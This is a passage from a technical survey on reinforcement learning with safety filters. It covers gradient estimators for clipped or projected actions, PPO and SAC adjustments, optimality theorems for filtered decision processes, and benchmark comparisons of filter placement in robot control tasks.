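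In the example, if every action has an advantage of 1, the variance falls from 4 to about 1.9. For other advantage values, it falls by about 2.1 times the squared advantage of the boundary action, so the benefit depends on the size of the advantage estimates. If a policy almost always executes the boundary action, that action's true advantage is close to zero, but noisy estimates of it may still be large.

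Fujita and Maeda first tested the method in 2018 on problems with a single state, using five sampled actions per estimate. Over 10,000 repetitions, the two estimators had nearly the same average, and the new one varied less. The difference in variance was small when few actions crossed the limits, and the learning curves became hard to tell apart when each update used 100 sampled actions.

They then tested the new score on simulated robots with PPO and TRPO, two algorithms that limit how far each update can change the policy. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 17 controlled joints, the new score raised the average return over 10 million training steps from 3,107 to 3,650 with PPO and from 2,744 to 3,353 with TRPO. It made no clear difference on several other tasks, and PPO did slightly worse with it when the humanoid had to stand up.

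The method needs an adjustment when the reward depends on the raw action, for example through a penalty on the correction, because raw actions beyond the limit then no longer lead to the same reward. Fujita and Maeda solve this by using the ordinary raw score for the immediate reward and the averaged score for all later rewards.

Eisenach and colleagues extended the idea from clipping to any map that loses information about the action. If the environment responds only to the mapped action, an estimator can use the score of the mapped action's distribution instead of the raw action's. This leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged and does not raise the estimator's variance. The variance it removes comes from information in the raw action that never reaches the environment.

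In their 2018 experiments, each action was a direction, so the length of the raw vector had no effect. The new estimator had about half the variance of the standard one, both at the start of training and after the policy converged. With it, the agent also learned faster on a navigation task and won more often in the video game *King of Glory*.

A safety projection is another such map, so the theorem applies to it under mild conditions. The difficulty is computing the boundary probabilities, although this is easy for a flat boundary and a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Suppose the safe set is the half-space $0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2 \le 1$, the mean is $(1.7, 0.6)$ and the standard deviation is 0.5. The component along the boundary's normal then has mean 1.5 and a limit of 1, as in the table. For a draw beyond the boundary, the score is 0.58 along the normal plus the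 ordinary score along the boundary. At a corner, the estimator requires the probability of a wedge of raw actions, which usually has to be computed by numerical integration. The raw score avoids this calculation but is noisier.

### Distributions that stay within the limits

Another option is to use a distribution that never proposes an action beyond the limits. In *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017) used the Beta distribution, which assigns probability only to a bounded interval, and called the resulting policy bias-free. In their experiments, it learned faster and scored higher than a Gaussian policy, both with TRPO and with ACER, an algorithm that reuses past experience.

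However, a clipped Gaussian's gradient is unbiased, for the reasons above, when it is computed with the raw score and correct advantages. Eisenach and colleagues note that whether clipping introduces bias depends on how the algorithm models the action-value function.

*Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "bias" differently, to mean a clipped Gaussian's tendency to choose boundary actions regardless of the task. It measures how often policies trained with PPO chose an action within the outermost 1 per cent at either end of its range. On five of six locomotion tasks, clipped Gaussians did this about 10 to 30 per cent of the time, with or without Fujita and Maeda's score. Distributions with built-in limits did it about 0 to 2 per cent of the time. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the mean of a trained Gaussian policy reached 3 to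 5, although the action limit was 1.

An unbiased gradient can cause this drift. When the boundary action is the best one, a noisy policy can execute it more often by moving its mean past the limit. In the example, moving the mean from 1.5 to 2 raises the share of boundary actions from 84 to 98 per cent. But this also weakens the gradient that could later bring the policy back. At a mean of 3, only about 3 draws in 100,000 fall below the limit, so the gradient is almost as weak as a deterministic policy's.

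Lee and colleagues compared six policies on eight tasks. The squashed Gaussian passes a normal draw through a function that flattens at the limits. The truncated Gaussian cuts off the normal curve at the limits and rescales the rest, and its adjusted version also narrows as the mean approaches a limit. The table shows normalised scores for two initial standard deviations, and higher scores are better.

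| Policy | Initial deviation 0.5 | Initial deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped Gaussian | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Clipped Gaussian, Fujita and Maeda's score | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Beta | 0.31 | not tested |
| Squashed Gaussian | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Truncated Gaussian | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Adjusted truncated Gaussian | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Avoiding the boundary did not improve performance by itself. The Beta policy scored lowest, unlike in the 2017 results with other algorithms. The adjusted truncated Gaussian did best, probably because it can still settle close to a limit when a task requires it. That ability matters for safety layers because the best safe action often lies on the boundary. However, the ranking may not carry over to safety layers, because their limits change with the state and the limits in these tasks were fixed.

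### PPO's probability ratios

PPO uses each batch of data for several updates. Because the policy changes between updates, PPO weights each sample by the ratio $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$. Once the ratio leaves a band, often 0.8 to 1.2, the sample no longer pushes the policy further in the same direction.

If an update moves the mean in the example from 1.5 to 1.6, the probability of executing 1 rises from 84.1 to 88.5 per cent, so the correct ratio for that action is 1.05. Inserting the executed action into the raw density gives a ratio of 0.80, as if the action had become much less likely. The ratio, like the score, must therefore be computed from the raw action.

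Raw ratios are correct on average, but PPO clips each draw's ratio separately. A raw draw of 2.2 has a ratio of 1.30, which is outside the clipping range. If its advantage is positive, it contributes no gradient for the rest of the update, even though the probability of the executed action has risen by only 5 per cent. An implementation can avoid this by replacing the raw draw's log-density with the log-probability of landing on the boundary, as Fujita and Maeda recommend for their method.

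Markgraf and colleagues leave PPO and SAC out of their theoretical comparison because the algorithms' extra features would require long separate derivations. Gros and colleagues prove their result for the basic policy gradient. PPO follows that gradient at the start of each batch, when all probability ratios equal 1, but later updates also depend on the clipping range.

### SAC's entropy bonus

SAC maximises the return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are. The usual formula averages the negative log-density, so it can't be applied to executed actions with a point mass, which have no density. The practical choice is the entropy of the raw actions, but this rewards randomness that the filter then removes.

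Suppose the mean is 3 and the limit is still 1. Doubling the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 raises the raw entropy by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, yet the machine still executes the boundary action about 98 per cent of the time. The policy can therefore increase its entropy bonus outside the safe set while barely reducing its return. SAC usually squashes its draws to keep them within the actuator limits, which restricts this effect, but the effect may persist if the safe set is only a small part of that range.

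Evidence from PPO also supports this. When Lee and colleagues added an entropy bonus to PPO with a clipped Gaussian, the share of boundary actions increased and performance generally fell, though on some tasks it fell only slightly or even improved. This is only indirect evidence about SAC behind a safety filter, because the algorithm and the type of limit both differ.

SAC also computes its policy gradient differently. It writes each draw as the mean plus scaled noise and differentiates the critic with respect to the result. If the critic evaluates executed actions, the gradient for each draw must be multiplied by the filter's Jacobian. In the opening example, the Jacobian is 1 for the 16 per cent of draws below the limit and 0 for the others, so the average gradient is 0.16. Without the Jacobian it would be 1, more than six times the correct value.

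Draws from some distributions can't be written this way. *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) trains SAC with a Beta policy by implicitly differentiating the sampling step.

The missing density is one reason to keep the filter outside a stochastic policy, as Walter and colleagues did for PPO and SAC.

### Which actions to store

Off-policy algorithms such as SAC keep past steps in a replay buffer. If the buffer contains only executed actions, the algorithm can still train a critic of executed actions, but it must also project the next action when it estimates the value of the next state, as Markgraf and colleagues point out. Aliasing makes the raw actions impossible to recover, and without them the algorithm can't compute a raw score, a PPO ratio or a penalty on the correction.

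If the buffer contains only raw actions, the software can run the filter again to find the executed ones, but this works only if the filter hasn't changed. If the filter uses a model that improves during training, it might have changed a raw action of 2.0 to 1.0 at the original step but would now change it to 1.2. The stored reward came from executing 1.0, so pairing it with 1.2 gives the critic false data.

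Storing both actions avoids these problems and adds only a few numbers per step. But when the filter changes, old data still becomes invalid for a critic of raw actions, because the same raw action now has different consequences. A critic of executed actions can keep using the old data, since the machine's response to an executed action doesn't depend on the filter.

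## Can an agent trained behind a safety filter still find the best safe policy?

An unbiased gradient helps only if the problem the agent is solving has the right solution, and a safety filter changes that problem. Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a perfect filter does not lower the return an agent can eventually reach, provided that the same filter stays in place after training, although many researchers have suspected that filters do lower it. Gros and colleagues showed in 2020 that projecting the best unconstrained action generally does not give the best safe one. The two results are compatible because the first concerns an agent that learns with the filter in place, while the second concerns one that learns the best unconstrained action and has it projected afterward.

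### Two problems with the same optimum

Oh and colleagues compare two learning problems. In the constrained problem, the agent may use any policy that avoids failure with probability one. A policy that ever takes an action outside the safe action set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ has some chance of failing later, so the agent must choose from this set in every state.

In the *filtered decision process*, the filter $\Phi$ is part of the environment, so the agent can propose any action and use any ordinary learning algorithm. Both problems are restricted to $\Omega^*$, the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever.

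For a perfect filter, which always outputs a safe action and never changes one, the theorem has three parts:

- training is safe, whatever the policy proposes;
- an algorithm that converges on every discounted decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one;
- a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, run through the same filter, is safe and within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

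Safety follows by induction because each episode starts in $\Omega^*$ and every executed action keeps all possible next states there. The filtered process is also a discounted decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, so a convergence proof for all such processes applies to it.

The argument for optimality compares the Bellman equations of the two problems. A Bellman equation expresses the best return from a state through the best returns from the states that may follow. For the filtered process it is

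$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,\Phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \Phi(s,a)\big] \Big\},$$

and for the constrained problem it is

$$V(s) = \sup_{u \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, u\big] \Big\}.$$

As $a$ ranges over all raw actions, $\Phi(s,a)$ takes exactly the safe actions as its values, so the two right-hand sides are equal. For example, when the car is at distance 2 and speed 1.5, raw accelerations from $-1$ to $1$ produce executed accelerations from $-1$ to about 0.14. Because $\gamma$ is below one, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return is the same in both problems.

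The learned policy achieves this expected return on the real machine when its actions pass through the filter, because the executed actions are the same as in training.

The proof doesn't depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so a perfect filter that projects allows the same best return as a perfect filter that switches to full braking. The filter doesn't depend on the reward, so an engineer can build it once and reuse it for other tasks on the same machine, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

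### Many raw policies, one best behaviour

Markgraf and colleagues prove a related theorem about treating the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In both cases, the state leads to a raw action, the filter turns the raw action into an executed action, and the executed action leads to a reward and a next state. Every raw policy therefore corresponds to a safe policy with the same return.

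Conversely, given any safe policy, a designer can construct a raw policy that behaves identically by choosing, for each executed action, any raw action that the filter maps to it. The executed action itself always works, because the filter leaves it unchanged. The best return is therefore the same for both placements.

This theorem holds even if the filter rejects some safe actions. It shows that the two placements are equally good for a given filter. Oh and colleagues' theorem instead compares the result with the best safe policy, so it requires a perfect filter.

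Many raw policies can be optimal because the agent can choose any matching raw action. Suppose the charger is right at the wall, and the car makes decisions very frequently and starts at rest at distance 4. The fastest safe drive is full throttle for two time units, which brings the car to distance 2 at speed 2, and then full braking for two more.

Behind a perfect projecting filter, a policy that proposes full throttle in every state produces exactly this drive. Once the car reaches the edge of $\Omega^*$, full braking is the only safe action, so the filter executes it. The policy is optimal even though it ignores the wall and the filter overrides it for half the drive. If the car starts at distance 2 and speed 2, the filter overrides the same policy at every step until the car stops. A policy that brakes on its own at the right moment earns the same return without ever triggering the filter.

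Projection allows this freedom only when the best safe action lies on the boundary, because the only raw action that projects to an action in the interior of the safe set is that action itself. Neither theorem implies that the agent will learn the policy that respects the constraint without the filter, so which policy it learns is an empirical question.

### Why projecting an unconstrained optimum can fail

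Gros and colleagues studied Q-learning, in which the agent learns the action-value $Q$ of the best policy and then picks the action with the highest value. A designer could make this choice safe by projecting that action onto the safe set, or by searching only among safe actions. They prove that the restricted search gives the best safe policy if $Q$ is correct for all safe actions, but projection does not guarantee this.

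Suppose that two motors push the same load with forces $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the return is

$$Q(u) = -\tfrac12 (u-c)^\top W (u-c), \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{bmatrix} 1\\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this out gives

$$Q(u) = -\tfrac12\Big[0.8\,(u_1+u_2-1)^2 + 0.2\,\big((u_1-1)^2 + u_2^2\big)\Big].$$

The return depends mostly on the total force, which should be 1. Ideally the first motor supplies all of it, at $(1,0)$, where the loss $-Q$ is zero. But a safety constraint requires $u_1 \le 0$.

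Projection moves $(1,0)$ to $(0,0)$. Neither motor pushes, and the loss is 0.5. If the first force stays at 0 but the second can vary, the return is

$$Q(0,u_2) = -\tfrac12\,(1 - 1.6\,u_2 + u_2^2),$$

which peaks at $u_2 = 0.8$ with a loss of only 0.18. The return's slope at $(0,0.8)$ is $(0.36, 0)$, which points straight out of the safe set, so this is the best safe action.

Projection misses the best safe action because it changes only the unsafe component, while the best response to losing one motor is to use the other. For a flat boundary and a quadratic return, projecting an unsafe optimum gives the best safe action if and only if the return's slope along the boundary is still zero after the correction. Here the correction raises that slope from 0 to 0.8. If the off-diagonal entries of $W$ were zero, neither motor's best setting would depend on the other, and projection would be optimal.

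An agent trained behind the projection maximizes a different return. The projection maps every raw action with $a_1 \ge 0$ to $(0,a_2)$, so the agent receives $Q(0,a_2)$. The raw action $(1,0)$ is therefore no longer optimal, and gradient ascent from there raises the second component until it reaches $(1,0.8)$. The filter still sets the first component to 0 every time, so the executed action is $(0,0.8)$, the best safe one. The counterexample is therefore consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues.

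The two methods also give the critic different data. Oh and colleagues store the raw action with the outcome of the executed one, so their critic can learn that proposing $(1,0)$ leads to a loss of 0.5. In Gros and colleagues' setting, the critic learns only about safe actions. Its values outside the safe set are extrapolations, and its highest value may lie there only because the critic has no data there to correct it.

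Their restricted search avoids this problem, but the agent must also restrict the search when it estimates the next state's value during learning. SARSA, a variant, needs no such change because it uses the next action actually taken, which is already safe. For continuous actions, the search can be difficult if $Q$ is a neural network with several local maxima.

The resting points that CBF filters can create beside obstacles reflect a similar mismatch over time. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) derives conditions under which these points are stable when a quadratic program combines a CBF with a Lyapunov function, which decreases as the system approaches its goal. The points can appear even for a linear system with one convex obstacle.

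*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) shows where unwanted resting points can lie in more general systems. The paper's modified controller eliminates all such points inside the safe set and one type on its boundary.

These programs optimize only the current step, whereas the return also includes later rewards. A robot that gets stuck at an obstacle earns a lower return than one that steers around it, so if the filter permits the detour, the best policy in the filtered process takes it. The agent still has to discover the detour through exploration.

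### The same filter has to stay

The theorem applies to a policy and its filter together, and replacing the filter can lower the return even if the new one is also perfect. Suppose the full-throttle policy was trained with projection, and the projection filter is then replaced by one that brakes fully whenever the policy proposes an unsafe action. At distance 2 and speed 1.5, with actions lasting half a time unit, the car now brakes at $-1$ instead of accelerating at 0.14. It stays safe but arrives later.

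Removing the filter is worse. In the motor example, the raw action $(1,0.8)$ would then violate the constraint and push too hard, with a loss of 0.32 instead of 0.18. The policy has adapted its second component to the filter's correction.

The filter also has to stay the same during training. If its model improves with experience, the decision process changes too, and the convergence argument no longer applies directly. A predictive filter that falls back on a stored plan causes a subtler problem, because its output depends on both that plan and the current state. The proof would still work if the state included the stored plan.

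### What a conservative filter costs

Few systems have a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues note that computing $\Omega^*$ exactly by dynamic programming does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. In most cases, the definition of safety also requires bounded disturbances. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, even with a tiny probability, there may be no state from which an aircraft is certain to avoid failure, in which case $\Omega^*$ is empty.

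Practical filters therefore allow only actions they can verify, which Krasowski and colleagues describe as a subset of the safe ones. The proof still works with this smaller set in place of $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$, but it then shows only that the agent can find the best policy among those limited to verified actions, and a better safe policy may exist.

In the motor example, suppose the filter adds a margin and requires $u_1 \le -0.5$. The best action it allows is then $(-0.5, 1.2)$, which has a loss of 0.405 instead of 0.18. More training can't close this gap. If the unconstrained optimum were $(-1,0)$ instead, the filter would allow it with or without the margin, so the margin wouldn't increase the loss.

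At distance 2 and speed 1.5, the barrier function $h = d - v^2/2$ with $\alpha(h) = h$ limits the car's acceleration to at most about $-0.42$. The car must therefore brake, even though it could safely accelerate at 0.14 for the next half time unit.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, bound the total loss in performance from such restrictions in a somewhat different setting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the rule rejects an action the agent proposes, a backup policy takes over, and the agent's training data records the episode as ending there with a penalty of $-1$. After training, the learned policy runs without the filter.

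Let $\pi^*$ be any policy to compare with, and let $p$ be the discounted probability that it would trigger the filter at some point. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the training problem, then

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,p + \varepsilon.$$

If $\pi^*$ triggers the filter in the training problem, it loses at most all later rewards, worth up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, plus the penalty of 1, for a total of at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. The learned policy's return in the training problem is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of $\pi^*$, and its return without the filter is at least as high as in training.

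With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If $\pi^*$ triggers the filter with probability 0.01, the filter lowers the return by at most 2 points. At a probability of 0.5, the bound is 100 points, which any policy satisfies. The bound is therefore useful only when the filter rarely interferes with good behaviour. A projecting filter that stays in place may reduce the return less per intervention, since the episode continues after each correction.

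Wagener and colleagues also prove that, among the rules of their type that provide the greatest safety, one leaves the most room for exploration. That rule rejects actions based on the lowest achievable probability of failure. This supports Oh and colleagues' advice to use the most permissive filter that still rejects every unsafe action.

### Experiments with learned filters

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety problems. In the first, a car with two driven wheels had to reach a goal among four pillars. In the second, it had to drive quickly along a circle. A square wall enclosed the area in both tasks, and crossing it or hitting a pillar counted as a violation. They trained the agents with SAC for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, with five runs per method.

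The car's observations have 72 dimensions in the goal task and 40 in the circle task, far too many for an exact filter. Oh and colleagues instead trained a fallback policy and a safety value function for 2 million steps, and built two filters from them:

- the value filter uses the learned safety value to decide whether a proposed action is safe;
- the rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car can come to a stop safely.

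The agents never violated a constraint with the rollout filter. They sometimes did with the value filter, because the learned value contains errors, but less often than two unfiltered baselines, plain SAC with episodes that ended at a violation and CPO, which limits the expected cost of violations.

On the goal task, the agents with either filter earned about the same return and did at least as well as plain SAC. CPO caught up only after much longer training. On the circle task, the agents with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned a clearly higher return than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filtered agents collected more useful data because agents without a filter crash often when driving fast near a wall.

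These results show that filtering doesn't have to reduce performance, but we can't tell whether the agents found the best safe policy, because its return is unknown for these tasks. The zero violations cover only the training of the task policy, which began after the fallback policy had learned by trial and error in simulation. For the value filter, Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds on each task and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations.

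More importantly for safety layers, when either filter rejects an action, it switches to the fallback policy instead of projecting the action. This difference can affect learning. In Krasowski and colleagues' 2022 benchmark on a pendulum and a quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions performed better than projecting them, averaged over five algorithms. Good results with a fallback policy are therefore weak evidence about projection.

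### An optimum that gradient ascent can miss

The convergence part of the theorem requires an algorithm that converges on every decision process of the stated kind, not just on the same task without the filter. Oh and colleagues give the example of tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action and converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Policy gradient methods with neural networks generally have weaker guarantees, such as convergence to a point where the gradient is zero. Projection can create such points where the original task had none, as in the earlier half-space example, so the gradient may not lead to the best safe policy even though that policy is still optimal in the filtered process.

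Markgraf and colleagues also caution that their equal-value theorem has limited practical use, because agents rarely find optimal policies in continuous problems. In their experiments with TD3, a successor of DDPG that also trains a deterministic policy, several runs failed to converge when the filter was part of the policy. They saw no such failures when the filter was part of the environment, even though the best achievable return is the same in both cases.

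## Should learning treat the filter as part of the environment or part of the policy?

The best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy, so the choice depends on how well the agent learns in practice. The two options differ in which action the critic evaluates and in whether the policy's gradient passes through the projection.

### An early comparison on a robot arm

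In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated six-joint industrial arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle or itself. A quadratic program enforced 36 limits on the joints and 20 on collisions. The arm's stochastic policy learned with TRPO over 7,000 episodes. They compared four rules for which actions to execute and which to learn from.

| Actions executed | Actions in the policy update | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 |
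|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 5,350 |
| Projected | Raw | 4,950 |
| Projected | Projected | Did not reach it |
| Projected | Both, with a penalty on violations | 3,250 |

The filter is part of the environment when the agent executes projected actions but learns from the raw ones. A robot arm trained this way never collided, and it learned in slightly fewer episodes than an unfiltered arm, which did not learn to avoid collisions well.

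Learning only from projected actions failed. Pham and colleagues suspected that these actions were at first too far from the raw ones to represent the policy. The update also treated them as draws from the raw distribution, which biases the score. The rule that used both kinds of action learned fastest, but it also included a penalty and updated the policy twice per batch, so its speed is weak evidence about whether to treat the filter as part of the environment or part of the policy.

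The layer was differentiable, but none of the four rules passed a gradient through it. Markgraf and colleagues later cited this work as an earlier report of convergence problems with the filter in the policy. But a vanishing Jacobian can't have caused the 2017 failure, because the update contained no Jacobian.

### A benchmark without a clear winner

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura et al., 2023) compared 13 algorithms on four simulated robots, with ten training runs for each combination. Most constraints limited the motors' power or torque, which restricted the actions but did not guarantee that the robot stayed safe later.

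Three of the algorithms were versions of TD3 that used projection without a penalty. One treated the filter as part of the environment and another treated it as part of the policy. The third mixed the two approaches, training its critic on executed actions but updating its policy using the critic's gradient at the raw action, as if there were no filter. The table shows average returns on the eight tasks where all three versions ran with the same batch size.

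| Robot and limit | Mixture | Filter in environment | Filter in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, torques inside a disc | −4.65 | 17.81 | 19.12 |
| Arm, net power up to 0.3 | 17.32 | 18.17 | 17.72 |
| Arm, net power up to 1 | 17.44 | 17.32 | 18.01 |
| Arm, net power up to 3 | 17.59 | 17.32 | 16.48 |
| Arm, positive power only | 17.90 | 17.58 | 17.54 |
| HalfCheetah, net power | 4,108 | 5,826 | 7,053 |
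| Hopper, positive power only | 3,166 | 3,193 | 3,154 |
| Walker, positive power only | 2,138 | 3,409 | 2,837 |

Treating the filter as part of the environment worked better on five tasks, and treating it as part of the policy worked better on three. Only the gaps on the arm with the disc and HalfCheetah are more than twice their standard error, and both favour treating the filter as part of the policy.

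The comparison on the last three robots overstates how well the filter in the policy performs relative to the filter in the environment. Differentiating through the projection was so slow that Kasaura and colleagues had to reduce the batch to 16 states for this comparison. With its normal batch size, TD3 with the filter in the environment scored 8,255 on HalfCheetah, 3,354 on Hopper and 4,460 on Walker. On all three, this was higher than the filter in the policy scored with small batches. On four other tasks, cvxpylayers could not express the constraints, so there are no results for the filter in the policy.

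On HalfCheetah, the projection layer also outscored Lin and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe method, which avoids differentiating the projection. With batches of 16 states, the layer averaged 7,053 and the Frank–Wolfe method 5,984. In Lin and colleagues' own experiment under the same power limit, the Frank–Wolfe method did better, so we can't tell from the loss of gradient alone which method learns better there.

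The mixture failed badly on several tasks, including the arm with the disc. Its policy relied on the critic's slope at raw actions outside the safe set, where the critic had no data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common advice to train the critic on executed actions, since it would otherwise assign outcomes to actions the machine never applied. For an algorithm like TD3, that advice works only if the policy update also evaluates the critic at the executed action and includes the filter's Jacobian. A critic trained on raw actions is equally valid, because each raw action has a well-defined return in the filtered decision process.

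Kasaura and colleagues recommended SAC with the filter in the environment as a good first choice, since it ranked among the top three on most tasks, with or without a penalty. They did not test SAC with a differentiable projection layer, because the executed actions have no ordinary density, so their ranking can't show whether SAC learns better with the filter in the environment or in the policy.

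### When the two placements are identical

For some algorithms, the choice makes no difference at all. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for stochastic policies whose critic estimates only the value $V(s)$ of a state. An example is A2C, a basic actor-critic algorithm. It estimates the advantage from the rewards and states that follow an action:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

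The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on later rewards. The formula contains no action, so the critic does not depend on whether the designer regards the raw or the executed action as the agent's choice. The score uses the raw action in both cases because this makes the gradient unbiased when the action is projected.

Suppose the policy draws a raw acceleration of 0.16 for the car, from a distribution with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.05, and the filter reduces it to 0.14 before execution. The reward is $-1$, the critic's values are $-6$ before the step and $-5$ after it, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0$. The advantage estimate is $-1 - 4.5 + 6 = 0.5$. The score with respect to the mean is $0.06/0.0025 = 24$, so the draw contributes 12 to the gradient for the mean. All of these numbers are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment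 or part of the policy.

The full result follows by induction. If both versions start with the same parameters and random draws, they collect the same data and make the same first update to the policy and the critic. They therefore begin the next step with the same parameters, and so on throughout training.

Markgraf and colleagues prove the lemma for algorithms that follow the basic policy gradient. The same reasoning covers PPO with a state-value critic if it computes its probability ratios from raw actions, because its update is then the same for both placements. It doesn't cover TD3 or SAC, whose critics take an action as input.

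With such algorithms, a designer can treat the filter as part of the environment without losing any gradient information that treating it as part of the policy would provide. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this with IPPO, a version of PPO in which each agent learns separately. Robots compete in 8,192 parallel simulations, and each robot has its own filter. Their policies receive no information about the filter and no penalty for its corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also trains its task policy on data from the current filtered policy, with no safety term in the reward.

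### TD3 and A2C on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested both placements with A2C and with TD3, whose critic does evaluate actions. They tuned each algorithm without a filter and kept those settings for every filtered version. The tasks were:

- **Pendulum:** balance upright using one motor.
- **Quadrotor:** hover at a fixed point using two thrusts, despite disturbances.
- **Navigation:** steer a point robot to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which lies between the start and the goal.
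- **Energy:** run a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature near a set point at low cost.

Markgraf and colleagues trained each method seven times and evaluated each run with ten random seeds. The table gives average returns without any penalty on corrections, where values closer to zero are better. The last column compares TD3's time for 10,000 training steps with the filter in the policy to its time with the filter in the environment.

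| Task | A2C, either placement | TD3, filter in environment | TD3, filter in policy | Time ratio for TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −11.5 | −10.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −49.4 | −66.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −34.2 | −51.3 | 3.6 |
| Energy | −14.1 | −16.1 | −26.5 | 12.3 |

As the lemma predicts, the two versions of A2C had identical returns on every task. Both failed on the pendulum, where the filter corrected about 170 actions per episode. A2C did far worse than TD3 on the pendulum but better than either version of TD3 on the navigation and energy tasks, so the choice of algorithm can matter more than the filter's placement.

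TD3 performed about equally well with either placement on the pendulum, and better with the filter in the environment on the other three tasks. Several runs on those three tasks failed to converge when the gradient passed through the filter, which raised the standard deviation of the return from 6.8 to 16.8 on the quadrotor and from 8.8 to 19.3 on the energy task. An average of −66.3 therefore combines runs that learned reasonably well with runs that did not. On the navigation task, the standard deviation was already about 20 with the filter in the environment, partly because the start, goal and obstacles change with every episode. With only seven training runs, the size of the gap between placements on that task is uncertain.

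The filter's activity fits this pattern. On the quadrotor, it corrected an average of 194 actions per evaluation episode with the filter in the environment and almost 200 with it in the policy, so the Jacobian loses rank at nearly every step. On the pendulum, where the action has one component, a single active constraint removes the whole gradient, but the averages were only about 0 and 4, so the policy received the full gradient almost everywhere. But frequent corrections can also result from failed learning, so these counts don't prove that the lost gradient caused the failures.

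Training takes longer with the filter in the policy because updates also require projections. With the filter in the environment, each step on the machine needs one projection and updates need none. With the filter in the policy, training the critic on a batch of 100 states requires 100 projections of next actions, and each policy update requires another 100, plus their derivatives. The ratio was lowest on the navigation task, where the filter only had to check that an action lay in a known set. On the other tasks, it had to check that all possible next states lay inside a safe set, which is a larger optimisation problem.

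Adding penalties hardly changed the training time. The versions with penalties took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train as TD3 with the filter in the environment. These ratios depend heavily on cvxpylayers, and faster projection software such as Πnet could reduce them. With the software used here, training the quadrotor once with the filter in the policy takes about as long as training it twelve times with the filter in the environment.

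### Why an inaccurate critic can help

With perfect critics, action aliasing would affect both versions of TD3 equally. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difference in their experiments to errors in the learned critics. If a critic of raw actions blurs the edge of the plateau, as in the earlier half-space example, its gradient can still point towards the safe set and move the policy back inside. When the filter is part of the policy, the Jacobian removes a component of the critic's gradient, and no critic error can restore it.

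This advantage isn't guaranteed. In the cart-pole experiments with a Koopman model, the filter was part of the environment, but four of ten runs still ended with a flat critic and never learned. The absence of failed runs in Markgraf and colleagues' tests may therefore not carry over to tasks where the filter maps much of the action range to one action early in training.

### When differentiating through the filter pays off

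A smooth critic can also be a disadvantage, because it may blur a sudden change that the policy needs to anticipate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) reported a case where treating the filter as part of the policy worked better. The SAC agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a lane and had to keep its distance from the cars in front and behind while accelerating and braking as little as possible.

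The agent learned much faster when gradients passed through the CBF filter than when the filter was part of the environment. In the latter case, several of the ten runs never produced a useful policy. Emam and colleagues explain that the filter could make the car brake or accelerate hard, which appears to the agent as a sharp change in the car's dynamics.

Suppose the reward is $-u^2$ for an executed acceleration $u$, and the policy proposes 0. While the gap is large, the filter leaves the action unchanged and the immediate reward is 0. When the gap closes, the filter may change the action to $-5$, and the immediate reward for the same proposal falls to $-25$. A critic that takes the raw action as input has to use data to learn when this change occurs. If the critic takes the executed action instead, its input is 0 in the first case and $-5$ in the second, and the immediate reward is $-u^2$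 in both.

The filter also used a model of unknown disturbances, and the filter changed as this model improved during training. This may have added to the advantage, because data collected before the filter changes stays valid for a critic that evaluates executed actions but can mislead one that evaluates raw actions.

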